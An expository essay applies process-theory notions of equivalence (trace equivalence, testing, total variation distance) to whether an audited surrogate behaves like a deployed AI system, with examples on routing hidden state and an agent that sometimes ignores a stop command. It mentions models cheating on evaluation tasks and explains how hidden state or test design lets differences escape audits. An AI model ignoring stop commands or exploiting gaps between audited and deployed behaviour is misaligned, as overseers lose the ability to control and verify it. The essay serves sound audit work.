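# When an audited surrogate counts as behaving the same as a deployed AI system

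## What an audited surrogate is, and how behaviour is described

An audit of an AI system produces findings for other people to rely on, such as that a chatbot refuses requests for help with weapons, or that a coding agent stays out of files it shouldn't open. The findings concern the deployed system, meaning the AI as its users meet it. But auditors often examine a substitute, called a surrogate, which may be a smaller model, an older one, or a copy of the same model in a closed test environment. How much an auditor can conclude about deployed system D from examining surrogate S depends on whether S and D behave the same.

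What "behaves the same" means is an old question in theoretical computer science. Researchers have asked it since about 1980 about programs that keep interacting with their surroundings, and they have arrived at a whole family of answers, which disagree even about very small systems. To use any of them on an AI product, one first has to settle what the product consists of and how much of it an observer can see. (An observer, here, is anyone who interacts with a system and tries to tell it from another: an auditor, a user, an attacker.)

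D includes more than a model. RUSI (2026), the British defence and security think tank, distinguishes the model from the system, which is the product built around it: the interface, the flow of data in and out, the filters for unsafe content and the setting in which it all runs. RUSI adds that one model can be used in many systems with different risks. An auditor can therefore have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) as D and still be examining a surrogate.

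METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, was roughly in that position with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought, the working notes the model writes before it answers. METR ran its software tasks on an agent harness, the program that feeds a model its instructions and carries out its tool calls. It cautioned that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can change how often a model cheats. The extra access made the evaluation more informative, but customers do not get the railfree version or the raw reasoning, so findings that rest on them need some argument before they apply to the product.

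### Why auditors work on substitutes

*Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives reasons to test a proxy in place of a critical AI system. Testing the system itself may expose testers and the public to serious harm, require operating conditions that are nearly impossible to arrange, or cost too much given how unlikely the scenario is. The main example is a robot vacuum cleaner that stands in for a self-driving vehicle in tests of obstacle avoidance.

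Laplante and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on being able to demonstrate and measure similarity. They first fill in a template of attributes, including where the machine operates, what it is for, which algorithm it runs and its programming language. The vacuum cleaner and the vehicle match in every entry except the score for social consequences, and both get the top score for human risk. The template compares designs, so two machines could have identical entries and still swerve differently. In a later phase, testers compare behaviour by running the same scenarios on the proxy and on the critical system.

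Surrogates for general-purpose AI are usually of five kinds, and one surrogate can belong to several. A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one's answers. A compressed model is the original with its numbers rounded to fewer bits or some of its parts removed. The common reason for using either is to save money, since a thorough evaluation may take many thousands of long conversations and a small model is much cheaper to run. Distillation needs only the larger model's answers, so it also works without direct access to that model, but the provider may not permit it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic runs safety classifiers against distillation on its Fable models and blocks requests that try to extract the models' reasoning.

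An open stand-in is a model with public weights that an auditor studies in place of a model whose weights are secret. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) calls this the surrogate problem. Most techniques for examining a model's internal workings need full access to them, but the interfaces to closed models provide at most the probabilities of a few likely next tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes). The Claude and GPT-5 families don't provide even those. Researchers outside the laboratories therefore have to study small open models and hope that the results generalise. *Surrogate Fidelity* tests whether they do and reports mixed results.

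Earlier versions become surrogates because an outside evaluator needs weeks to test a model before launch, and the developer keeps training it in the meantime. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, for example, it tested an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released. An audited version also becomes a surrogate after launch whenever the provider updates the product without repeating the audit.

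The last kind is the sandboxed copy, which is the same model with imitation tools, files and networks around it. Testers use it when a real test would be dangerous, such as finding out whether an agent can break into a company's network. The UK AI Security Institute runs its hacking tests on simulated networks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute stresses that these tests do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get, and that its networks did not yet include active defenders or any penalty for setting off alarms. Sandboxes also let a developer repeat everyday work at scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation run on more than 54,000 tasks from staff use of Codex, the company's coding agent. The new model drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour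 as its predecessor.

### Transition systems, traces and hidden state

The standard way to describe behaviour exactly is the transition system, and almost every formal description of interacting programs is based on it. A transition system consists of a set of states, a set of labels, a starting state, and a list of steps, each written as a triple (from this state, with this label, to that state). *A Short Introduction to Process Theory* (Middelburg, 2016) begins with the example of a counter that can go up to some limit, say 3. Its states are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it starts at 0. A step labelled "inc" leads from each state below 3 to the next number up, and a step labelled "dec" leads from each state above 0 to the next number down.

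The labels are what an observer sees. A trace is the sequence of labels in one run, so "inc, inc, dec" is a trace of the counter and "dec, inc" is not, because the counter cannot go below 0. Anyone who has watched the counter from the beginning knows its state, which is 1 after "inc, inc, dec". In most systems, the trace reveals less about the state. Bisping, Jansen and Nestmann (2021), in *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once*, describe a machine that, once activated, is either in a state that offers two actions, b and c, or in a state where it can only be deactivated. The step into either state is labelled "activate", so an observer who has seen only the activation cannot know which state the machine is in, even though the state affects what it can do next. Hidden state is anything that affects later behaviour in this way without appearing in the trace.

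Language models choose their words partly at random, so the description needs probabilities, which a labelled Markov chain supplies. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) defines such a chain as having a finite set of states, a function τ that gives for each state the probabilities of the possible next states, and a function that gives each state one label. The labels are now on the states instead of the steps, but this is a matter of convention, since each label can be thought of as what the system shows on arriving in that state. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) says that the label captures all the observable information at that state.

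The probability of a trace follows by multiplying and adding. Take a run that starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₖ. Its probability is

τ(s₀, s₁) × τ(s₁, s₂) × … × τ(sₖ₋₁, sₖ).

Several runs may show the same labels, so the probability of a trace is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that produce it. If three runs with different hidden steps produce the same trace, with probabilities 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the trace has probability 0.35. Someone who has only the trace cannot tell which hidden steps the system took.

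The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state, so anything from the past that can still affect what happens next has to be part of the state. A chatbot that remembers what a user wrote an hour ago can be modelled this way if the state includes what it remembers.

A Markov chain also cannot represent a user who decides what to type. Bian and Abate mention the more general model that can, the labelled Markov decision process, in which a "policy" picks among several sets of transition probabilities at each step, based on the observations so far. In an audit, the tester is the policy. Once the tester's script is fixed, including the response to each possible reply, the result is an ordinary labelled Markov chain, to which most of the theory applies.

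### An AI agent in these terms

For an AI agent, the visible labels are the tokens of its replies, its tool calls, its refusals and any notices the product displays. A step can be a single token or a whole message, whichever suits the claim under audit. The state is everything that affects what comes next: the full text in front of the model, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users normally do not see), plus whatever the surrounding software keeps track of. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody will ever write the chain down. The description is still useful because it lets us say precisely what a claim of sameness means.

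Much of the hidden state in current products comes from routing, the choice of which model answers. Fortune (2025) reported at launch that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a set of models behind a router that switched to deeper reasoning when a question called for it. Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on a further router for sensitive and emotional subjects, which switched models temporarily, message by message. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Anthropic is currently more open about routing for its Fable models. When a safety check flags a request, an Opus model may answer instead; the user sees a notice, and the reply carries the name of the model that wrote it. The identity of the answering model is therefore visible to users of the Fable models, but it is hidden state for ChatGPT users who do not ask.

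Some hidden state belongs to the account or its surroundings, not the conversation. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it may become more likely to refuse requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Two people can therefore type the same words and get different answers, and an auditor's test account will be either flagged or not. Similarly, Anthropic explains that its checks on Fable cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

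Changes around a model can make a deployed system noticeably worse even when the weights stay the same. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the spring of 2026 to three such changes. One lowered the default reasoning effort. Another added a line to the system prompt to make replies shorter, and wider testing afterwards found a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models.

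The remaining change involved hidden state. Anthropic meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, so that old sessions would resume faster. A bug instead cleared it again on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Two sessions could show the same text on the screen and behave differently from then on, because one of them had been idle for more than an hour.

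Anthropic's own tests and its staff's daily use did not at first reproduce the problems. An experiment that ran only inside the company and a change in how the product displayed reasoning both made the lost reasoning harder to reproduce. The staff had in effect been using a surrogate without thinking of it as one. Anthropic announced that it would have more of them use the exact public build, among other measures.

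What counts as hidden depends on the observer. The raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol was part of the visible record for METR, but it is hidden state for a user who sees only the finished answer. A claim that two systems behave the same is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the labels, and with them the observer.

### Equivalences, one-sided relations and distances

Under an equivalence, S and D are either the same in the chosen sense or they are not. If S is equivalent to D, then D is equivalent to S. Equivalence is also transitive, so if a compressed model is equivalent to the original and the original is equivalent to the deployed system, the compressed model is equivalent to the deployed system. An auditor can extend this chain to as many systems as the evidence supports.

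One equivalence is finer than another if it separates every pair of systems that the other separates, and some further pairs. The machine that Bisping and colleagues describe can be compared with a second one. After activation, the first machine offers either b and c, or only deactivation. The second offers either b and deactivation, or c and deactivation. Both have the same traces: activation followed by b, by c, or by deactivation. An equivalence based only on traces therefore does not separate them. But the second machine can always be switched off after activation and the first sometimes cannot, which a safety auditor would want to know. A finer equivalence, based also on what a machine is unable to do at a given point, separates them.

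Bisping and colleagues define each notion of equivalence by a set of permitted observations. Two systems are equivalent if every permitted observation is true of both or of neither. With a larger set, fewer pairs of systems are equivalent, but those that are share more properties, so more of the auditor's findings about S hold for D.

Establishing probabilistic bisimilarity, a finer relation that matches systems state by state, takes more evidence than establishing trace equivalence. Given the whole chain, a computer can decide either one in time polynomial in the chain's size, as Fatmi and colleagues note. Auditors of AI systems have no such chain. They can collect transcripts, which bear directly on traces. To match states, they would need to know the states behind the transcript, or at least be able to return to the same moment in a run and continue from it several times, and a provider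 may allow neither.

A one-sided relation, such as refinement, is weaker than an equivalence. One system refines another if the second can do everything the first can, and possibly more. So if the deployed system D refines the surrogate S, and S never leaks a password, then D never does either. But a leak in S does not prove that D can leak one. One-sided relations can be chained, as equivalences can, but they cannot be reversed, so the auditor has to be sure which way the relation runs before applying a finding about one system to the other.

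Distances replace the yes or no with a number. This addresses a weakness of exact equivalence, which Fatmi and colleagues call notoriously sensitive to the precise values of the probabilities. If S complies with a certain request 10% of the time and D 12% of the time, they are not exactly probabilistically equivalent, and the result would be the same if the gap were ninety percentage points instead of two. Trials also cannot show that two such rates are exactly equal, only that they are probably close. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems assign to any one set of traces. In this example, if each run consists of that one request and ends in either compliance or refusal, the distance is 0.02. A distance of zero means that the probabilities of all traces agree. Distances can also be chained, but the bounds add up. If S is within 0.02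 of an intermediate version and that version is within 0.03 of D, we can conclude only that S and D are within 0.05 of each other.

### The session-routing example

A small made-up case shows how the different notions of sameness differ. A user opens a session with an AI service and always gets the same greeting. The user then makes one request, and the service either complies or refuses. The service has two models, one that always complies and one that always refuses, and it flips a fair coin to choose which one answers. The deployed system flips the coin at the start of the session, while the surrogate flips it only when the user makes the request.

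| Moment in the session | Deployed system | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Session opens | Hidden fair coin picks one of the two models | No coin flip |
| Opening reply | Standard greeting | The same greeting |
| Between the greeting and the request | One of two hidden states: "will comply" or "will refuse" | A single state |
| User makes the request | The model picked at the start answers | Fair coin picks a model, which answers |

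Real services also differ in when they make such choices. The ChatGPT router that Turley described decided message by message, much as the surrogate does. Anthropic's switch lasts longer, because a Fable conversation that has moved to an Opus model stays there until the user changes it back. Both services respond to the conversation's content rather than to chance, and Anthropic announces its switch. The hidden coin leaves out these details to keep the arithmetic simple.

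As labelled Markov chains, the two systems branch at different points. The deployed system has two states labelled "greeting" and enters each with probability ½. One is always followed by "comply" and the other by "refuse". The surrogate has a single "greeting" state, which leads to "comply" or "refuse" with probability ½ each. Bian and Abate open their paper with a chain of the same shape, in which one starting state branches at the first step and another at the second. Both systems show the same greeting while the user types the request, but the deployed system already holds one bit of hidden state that the surrogate lacks.

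## Trace equivalence: the same transcripts with the same probabilities

An auditor often has little besides transcripts, so an obvious first test of whether S and D behave the same is to compare their transcripts. *The Linear Time* (van Glabbeek, 1990) describes an observer watching a black box whose display shows the name of the current action. The observer writes down each name and may stop at any moment, so any initial part of a run also counts as a trace. Two systems are trace equivalent if the observer could write down exactly the same sequences for both. For S and D, this means T(S) = T(D), where T(S) is the set of all traces of S.

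This version is too generous for language models. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every string of tokens some probability, if only a minute one. Two such models with the same vocabulary therefore have the same set of traces, even if one almost always refuses a request and the other almost always complies. The useful version compares probabilities as well. S and D are trace equivalent in this sense if, for every finite trace w,

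P_S(w) = P_D(w),

where P_S(w) is the probability that a run of S begins with w.

Cheung, Stoelinga and Vaandrager (2007), in *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Processes*, justify comparing probabilities by giving the observer a reset button, so that the observer can record many fresh runs and apply statistical tests to them. They prove that two systems pass the same finite tests of this kind exactly when they have the same trace distributions.

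Their result also covers systems with open choices, which have no assigned probability, such as what a user types next. Researchers disagree about how to define trace equivalence for these systems. Bernardo, De Nicola and Loreti (2014), in *Revisiting Trace and Testing Equivalences for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes*, object that trace-distribution equivalence counts some systems as different even though they can perform the same traces with the same probabilities. An auditor can avoid the dispute by fixing the tester's script, so that the only remaining variation is random. But the probabilities then have to match for every script that the audit's claim covers, because a match under one script does not guarantee a match under another.

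### Which findings carry over

If S and D are trace equivalent, any claim that someone could check by reading one transcript is either true of both or false of both. In *Linear-Time Properties*, Katoen (2007) treats such a claim as the set of traces it allows, and a system satisfies the claim if all its traces are in that set. For example, "No run contains a forbidden tool call" is the set of all traces without that call. Katoen states that two systems that never terminate have the same traces if and only if they satisfy the same claims of this kind.

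A claim about single runs can depend on the order of events. Katoen's example is a cash machine that may pay out only after the customer has entered a correct PIN. An auditor can check this from the record up to the payment, but not from the moment of payment alone. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) audits the logs of AI products against rules of this type, such as not shipping a product until payment is confirmed, or not processing a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. A language model labels the events in the log, and a conventional program then checks their order. Small models used this way matched or beat frontier models that judged the logs on their own.

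The rules that Alamdari and colleagues check can also return a number, such as how often an event occurs. Trace-equivalent systems produce each number with the same probability, so their averages are also the same. If 3% of the surrogate's runs break the payment rule, 3% of the deployed system's runs break it.

Another of their rules is that a valid invoice must eventually be paid. Payment could always come after the log ends, so no finite log can prove a violation. In theory, trace-equivalent systems still have the same probability of eventual payment, because the probabilities of all finite traces determine those of endless runs. An auditor with finite logs has to add a deadline to the rule before testing it.

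The choice of labels determines how strict trace equivalence is. If the labels are tokens, a distilled model will almost never be equivalent to the original, because it would have to produce the same wording with the same probabilities. The two may still be equivalent if the labels are events such as "refund issued" or "request refused". Models that match on full transcripts also match on events, but the reverse doesn't always hold, so a match on events isn't enough to carry findings about wording from one model to the other.

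### Total variation distance and the guessing result

With P_S(E) for the probability that S produces a trace in the set E, the total variation distance between S and D is

d(S, D) = max over all E of |P_S(E) − P_D(E)|.

Chen and Kiefer (2014) note in *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* that the difference is largest for the set of traces that D produces at least as often as S, so there is no need to try every set. Adding up the absolute differences for all single traces and halving the total gives the same value.

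Suppose that a system can respond to a request by complying, refusing or asking a question. The deployed system D takes these actions with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the surrogate S with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The differences are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and half their sum is 0.10. The probability of complying differs by this amount, and no set of responses has a larger difference in total probability.

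Bian and Abate connect this number to an observer who tries to tell the systems apart. Someone secretly flips a fair coin to pick one of the systems, and the observer sees a single run and guesses which system produced it. The best possible observer is right with probability

½ + d/2.

To see why, let the observer guess D whenever the run falls in some set E, and S otherwise. The guess is right with probability ½ × P_D(E) + ½ × (1 − P_S(E)), which equals ½ + ½ × (P_D(E) − P_S(E)). The best choice of E maximizes P_D(E) − P_S(E), and that maximum is d.

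With d = 0, seeing the run doesn't help the observer, who is right half the time. With d = 0.1, as in the example, the best strategy is to guess D after compliance and S after anything else, which is right 55% of the time. With d = 1, the observer is always right.

The formula assumes an observer who knows the probabilities of both systems, so a real auditor may do worse. It also applies only to a single run, and a gap of 0.1 that is hard to notice in one run becomes plain over a few hundred.

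The distance d also limits the error in every finding about single runs, up to the horizon at which d was measured. Bian and Abate show that the probability that a run satisfies such a claim differs by at most d between the systems, because the claim picks out a set of traces. If S makes a forbidden tool call in 1% of runs and d is 0.1, D may make one in as many as 11%. A distance that looks small can therefore be too large to give a useful limit on how often rare, serious events happen. A distance of 1 may also be harmless. If the surrogate prints "test mode" above every reply and the deployed system never does, d is 1 because an observer can always tell them apart, even if the replies are otherwise the same.

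### One request and ten requests

In the session-routing example, the deployed system flips its hidden coin when the session opens, and the surrogate flips its coin when the user makes the request. With one request per session, there are two possible transcripts. The deployed system produces "greeting, comply" with probability ½ × 1, since it picks the complying model half the time and that model always complies. The surrogate produces the same transcript with probability 1 × ½. "Greeting, refuse" also has probability ½ under both systems. The two systems are therefore trace equivalent, the distance between them is 0, and an observer who sees a transcript can only guess which system produced it.

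Suppose a user makes ten requests in one session. The deployed system keeps the model it picked at the start, while the surrogate flips a new coin for every request. The deployed system complies with all ten with probability ½ and refuses all ten with probability ½. The surrogate complies with all ten only if all ten flips pick the model that complies, which has probability (½)¹⁰, or 1/1024.

| Requests in the session | Deployed system complies with all | Surrogate complies with all | Distance d | Best observer guesses right |
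|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.75 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/32 | 0.94 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/1024 | 0.998 | 99.9% |

The best observer guesses the deployed system if all the answers are the same, and the surrogate if they are mixed. With ten requests, this guess is wrong only when the surrogate gives ten identical answers.

The horizon is the number of steps over which an auditor compares behaviour, and two systems that match up to one horizon can differ over a longer one. The auditor could not detect this difference from the overall compliance rate, which is 50% for both systems however long the session. But if a harmful project needs help with ten separate steps, an audit of the surrogate would find that it helps with all ten in about one session in a thousand, while the deployed system does so in half of its sessions.

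### Deciding equality when both systems are known

The polynomial-time method for deciding whether two fully known finite chains are trace equivalent goes back to work by Schützenberger and Paz on closely related machines (Kiefer and Tang, 2020, *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes*). There are infinitely many traces, but linear algebra reduces the number that must be compared to a manageable one.

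The two chains can be treated as one chain with n states. Each trace w then has a list of n numbers, one for each state, giving the probability that a run from that state produces w. The average of this list, weighted by S's starting probabilities, is P_S(w), and weighting it by D's starting probabilities gives P_D(w). If the list for one trace is a sum of multiples of the lists for others, and S and D agree on those others, they must agree on that trace too. At most n of these lists can be independent, so it is enough to compare S and D on at most n well-chosen traces. The algorithm finds them by starting from the empty trace and adding labels at the front, keeping a new list only if it is not a sum of multiples of the lists already kept.

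*On the Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Probabilistic Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2011) gives a fast randomised procedure for checking equivalence that also returns a counterexample when the systems differ. For an auditor, the counterexample would be a transcript that one system produces more often than the other.

Deciding trace equivalence is harder without probabilities. Katoen and Noll (2013) state in *Trace equivalence* that comparing the sets of traces of two finite systems is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect it to need more than polynomial time. If a system has infinitely many states, there may be no algorithm at all. According to the survey *Equivalence-Checking on Infinite-State Systems*, almost all trace comparisons are undecidable even for programs whose only unlimited resource is a stack of stored symbols. An agent that can write an unlimited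 number of files has at least that much memory. Measuring how much two chains differ is also much harder than deciding whether they are equal.

The algebra does set a limit to the trouble with horizons. Chen and Kiefer show that if two chains with n states between them agree on all traces of length 2n, they agree at every length. The ten-request example needs seven states in all if we leave out the user's fixed requests, so a match on every trace of 14 labels would have settled the matter. (The chains in fact already differ after the greeting and two answers.)

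The limit doesn't help with a real AI product, which has an astronomical number of states. Hidden state may also take a long time to affect visible behavior. With the Claude Code bug, test sessions without an hour's pause would have matched the healthy version, however many were run.

### The case for and against relying on traces

The practical argument for trace equivalence is that it compares exactly what logs contain. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, and for an agent already in use, most of that evidence is a record of what it did. If S and D are trace equivalent in the labels the logs record, comparing logs from separate, fresh sessions cannot distinguish them, however many sessions there are.

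Vardi (2011), in *Branching vs. Linear Time*, defends trace-based equivalence from three principles: a system's description should specify all its relevant behaviour, observable behaviour should show in the system's inputs and outputs, and the basic test of whether systems are equivalent is how they behave inside larger ones. For transducers, a classical type of machine that turns inputs into outputs, the only notion of equivalence that fits these principles is based on traces.

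On this view, if traces miss something important, the remedy is to add it to the record. Van Glabbeek's basic observer cannot tell a stuck system from a slow one, because the last action stays on the display in both cases. If the display instead goes blank when the system gets stuck, the observer can record that too. A timeout entry in an agent's log would serve a similar purpose.

Most textbook treatments nevertheless regard trace equivalence as too coarse. Noll and Thiemann (2025), in *Trace Equivalence*, teach that it treats too many processes as equivalent. The usual objection is that it ignores what a system can refuse. For example, Bisping and colleagues describe two machines that have the same traces, although only one of them can always be switched off.

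Trace equivalence also ignores when a system makes its choices. Bian and Abate express the difference in a logic that can describe how probable later events are at a given moment. In the one-request version of the session example, the surrogate always has a ½ probability of complying once it has sent the greeting. The deployed system never has that probability after its greeting, because by then it is bound either to comply or to refuse.

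Defenders of trace equivalence can reply that no user would notice the difference. Van Glabbeek and Weijland report in *Branching Time and Abstraction* that finer equivalences are criticized mainly for drawing distinctions nobody can observe without extraordinary abilities, such as copying a system in mid-run. With AI services, though, some people may have such abilities. An engineer who can read the router's records knows the deployed system's answer before the user has typed the request. A tester who could save the session at the greeting and continue from it several times would get the same answer every time from the deployed system, but a mixture of answers from the surrogate.

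## Testing equivalence: no permitted test tells the systems apart

The overseer of an AI agent may need to stop it mid-task. If nobody issued the stop command during the logged sessions, the logs contain no evidence that it works, however many sessions they cover. An auditor has to issue the command and see what happens. Testing equivalence includes such interventions in the comparison. S and D are testing equivalent if no test from a stated class gives different results on the two.

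De Nicola and Hennessy's *Testing Equivalences for Processes* (1984) gave the idea its standard form. In it, a test is a process that runs together with the system under test. The two communicate by taking steps jointly, so a step labelled "stop" happens only if the test offers it and the system accepts it. Each can also take internal steps that the other doesn't see. The test has one extra action, which reports success. A run is successful if it reaches a state where the test can take that action. Any run that gets stuck or goes on forever without reaching such a state is unsuccessful.

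A system with open choices can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next, so passing can be defined in two ways. The system *may* pass the test if at least one possible run succeeds, and it *must* pass the test if every possible run succeeds. Two systems are may-equivalent if they may pass the same tests, and must-equivalent if they must pass the same tests.

### The stop command

Take two small agents, P and Q. A dot means "and then", and a plus sign marks an open choice:

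P = start.(work + stop)

Q = start.(work + stop) + start.work

After P starts, it is in a state that accepts either "work" or "stop". Q has two steps labelled "start". One leads to a state like P's, and the other leads to a state that accepts only "work". An observer who sees Q start cannot tell which state it is in.

P and Q have the same traces. Either can do nothing, or "start", or "start, work", or "start, stop". An auditor who collected every transcript each agent can produce would have two identical collections.

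Suppose the test is "start, then stop, then report success". With P, the test and P take the "start" step together, P accepts "stop", and the test reports success. The run can't go any other way, so P must pass. With Q, the run can go the same way, but Q can also enter the state that accepts only "work". The test then offers only "stop", so neither can move and the run ends without success. Q may therefore pass this test, but it doesn't have to.

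The must verdict matters for oversight because the overseer needs to be able to stop Q in every run, and the trace "start, stop" shows only that Q can be stopped in some run. If P is the surrogate and Q is the deployed system, the auditor will find that the stop command always works, when in the deployed system it sometimes fails. Auditing Q and deploying P is less dangerous. After starting, Q can do everything P can do, so P must pass every test that Q must pass, and the auditor would be too pessimistic about the stop command.

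Traces fail to distinguish P from Q in this example because the labels are poorly chosen. On a real product, a user can press the stop button at any time, whether or not the agent obeys. If the log records "stop requested" and "agent halted" as separate events, Q can produce the trace "start, stop requested, work" and P cannot. This is Vardi's remedy of adding the missing information to the record. But the new trace appears only in sessions where somebody presses the button, so the auditor still has to run the test.

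### Failures and endless runs

Two systems are equivalent under may-testing exactly when they have the same set of traces. De Nicola and Hennessy prove this with one test for each trace, which offers the trace's actions in order and then reports success. A system may pass the test exactly when it has that trace. P and Q have the same traces, so no may-test can separate them.

Must-testing also takes account of what a system can refuse. A failure here is a trace together with a set of actions that the system can refuse after it. Q, unlike P, has the failure ("start", {stop}), because after starting it can be in a state that does not accept "stop". *The Spectrum of Strong Behavioral Equivalences for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes* (Bernardo, De Nicola and Loreti, 2013) recounts that early work on comparing equivalences showed that testing with external observers gives the same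 equivalence as comparing failures.

For systems that cannot take internal steps forever, De Nicola and Hennessy show that a small family of must-tests is enough. Each test follows one trace and then offers a set of actions. The test succeeds if the system departs from the trace, or completes it and accepts one of the actions offered. P and Q share four traces, counting the empty one, and there are seven non-empty sets of the actions "start", "work" and "stop". Only two of the resulting 28 tests separate P from Q. Both follow the trace "start", then one offers only "stop" and the other offers "start" and "stop".

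Endless runs complicate the must verdict. *A unifying approach to probabilistic testing equivalences* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares four small systems that differ in whether they can loop. The table recasts them as agents that may or may not eventually accept a stop command. It also includes another verdict from the literature, fair testing, which a system passes if success is still possible from every point a run can reach.

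| What the agent does | May pass | Must pass | Passes fair test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gets to a point where it accepts "stop" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Either gets to that point or hangs forever | Yes | No | No |
| Can keep retrying its task, but can always still get to that point | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hangs forever | No | No | No |

Must-testing puts the agent that retries in the same class as the one that always hangs, because both can run forever without succeeding. Chen and colleagues regard this as a drawback and use may and fair testing instead. An overseer might prefer must-testing here, since fair testing sets no deadline and an agent could pass even if it took a week to stop. The practical solution is to add a time limit to the test.

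The must verdict also depends on which runs count as complete. *Just Testing* (van Glabbeek, 2023) gives the example of a component that loops forever beside another that needs only one step to succeed. If a run can count as complete even though the second component never takes its step, the system fails. If the tester assumes that a component eventually takes any step nothing else can block, the system passes. The same issue arises for an agent whose stop handler runs alongside its main loop, and which assumption is correct depends on whether the surrounding software eventually runs the handler.

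### Tests with chance

A must verdict doesn't depend on how likely a bad run is. An agent that ignores "stop" once in a million sessions gets the same verdict as one that ignores it half the time. No number of successful trials can establish that a system must pass. If an agent ignores "stop" in 1% of sessions, 100 trials will all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even 300 trials will all succeed about 5% of the time.

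Probabilistic testing therefore replaces the verdict with a probability of success. If all the choices in the system and the test are random, each test t has a single such probability, p(S, t) for the surrogate and p(D, t) for the deployed system. The two systems are equivalent for a class T of tests if

p(S, t) = p(D, t) for every t in T.

In the session-routing example with one request, a test that sends the request and succeeds if the system complies has a ½ probability of success with either system.

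Open choices make this harder, because each way of settling them can lead to a different probability. Theorists call whatever settles them a scheduler. In *Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes*, Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues keep the whole set of probabilities that different schedulers can produce. Their may-testing compares the two systems' highest probabilities, and their must-testing compares the lowest. For a stop command, the lowest probability is the one guaranteed however the choices are settled.

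A tester has to estimate these probabilities from repeated runs. The procedure in *Ioco Theory for Probabilistic Automata* (2015) is to run the machine m times, count how often each trace occurs, and use a hypothesis test to decide whether the frequencies fit the probabilities in the specification. In an audit, the surrogate would take the place of the specification. Any such procedure can reject a system that conforms or accept one that doesn't.

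Cheung and colleagues proved that statistics from finite tests with a reset button can distinguish two systems exactly when their trace distributions differ. The theorem assumes that the tester cannot save a run partway through and continue from that point several times. For systems with open choices, having the same trace distributions means that for every scheduler of either system, some scheduler of the other gives each trace the same probability. The theorem holds for "image finite" systems, roughly those in which each state has only finitely many possible steps with a given label.

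Tests of this kind therefore cannot distinguish P from Q. All the choices in P and Q are open ones, and Bernardo and colleagues prove that systems without chance have the same trace distributions exactly when they have the same traces. The tester in the theorem records the actions that occur but never offers "stop" while withholding "work", so Q's refusal would not show however much data the tester collected. To learn how the agent responds to the stop command, an auditor has to send it first and then apply the statistics to what the agent does next.

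### How much a test should be able to do

Researchers disagree about which tests to allow when both tests and systems can contain chance and open choices. Deng and colleagues found that tests with coin flips distinguish far more systems than ordinary tests do, even when the systems themselves involve no chance.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, two machines both start with the action a and then offer either b or c. The early machine chooses between b and c when it performs a, and the late machine chooses afterwards. Ordinary may and fair tests cannot separate them, but a test can if it performs a, flips a fair coin, and then offers only b after heads or only c after tails. The late machine can choose after the flip, so it can always match the coin, and its highest probability of success is 1. The early machine chooses before the flip, so its highest probability of success is ½.

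Whether this difference should count depends on what settles the late machine's choice. If it is server load, which is unrelated to the tester's coin, the late machine will also match the coin only half the time. If it is something that can react to the test, the late machine could match the coin with probability 1, and an auditor would want to treat the two machines as different. The mathematics allows both cases, so the auditor has to know enough about the product to tell which one applies.

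The session-routing example shows how a test can be too powerful. Suppose that after the greeting, the test makes an open choice between expecting compliance and expecting refusal, then sends the request and succeeds if the response matches. The deployed system flips its hidden coin before this choice, so a scheduler that can see the result can always pick the right expectation, and the test succeeds with probability 1. The surrogate flips its coin after the choice, so the best possible probability is ½. The test therefore tells the two systems apart, even though their transcripts have the same probabilities and an outside tester couldn't choose this way without seeing the router's records.

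Bernardo and colleagues discuss systems of this shape and compare the scheduler's advantage to an information leak. The scheduler can resolve the same choice differently depending on hidden state, which in effect lets the test work on several copies of the system partway through a run. *Testing Probabilistic Processes* (2009) similarly objects that this style of testing requires knowledge of the system's complete internal structure and leads to unrealistically high probability estimates.

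As a remedy, Bernardo and colleagues propose comparing the probability of success along each trace separately instead of adding up all the successes. In the session example, the deployed system's total of 1 consists of ½ from runs that end in compliance and ½ from runs that end in refusal. The surrogate can match either half, though not both under the same scheduler. The two systems are equivalent again when compared trace by trace.

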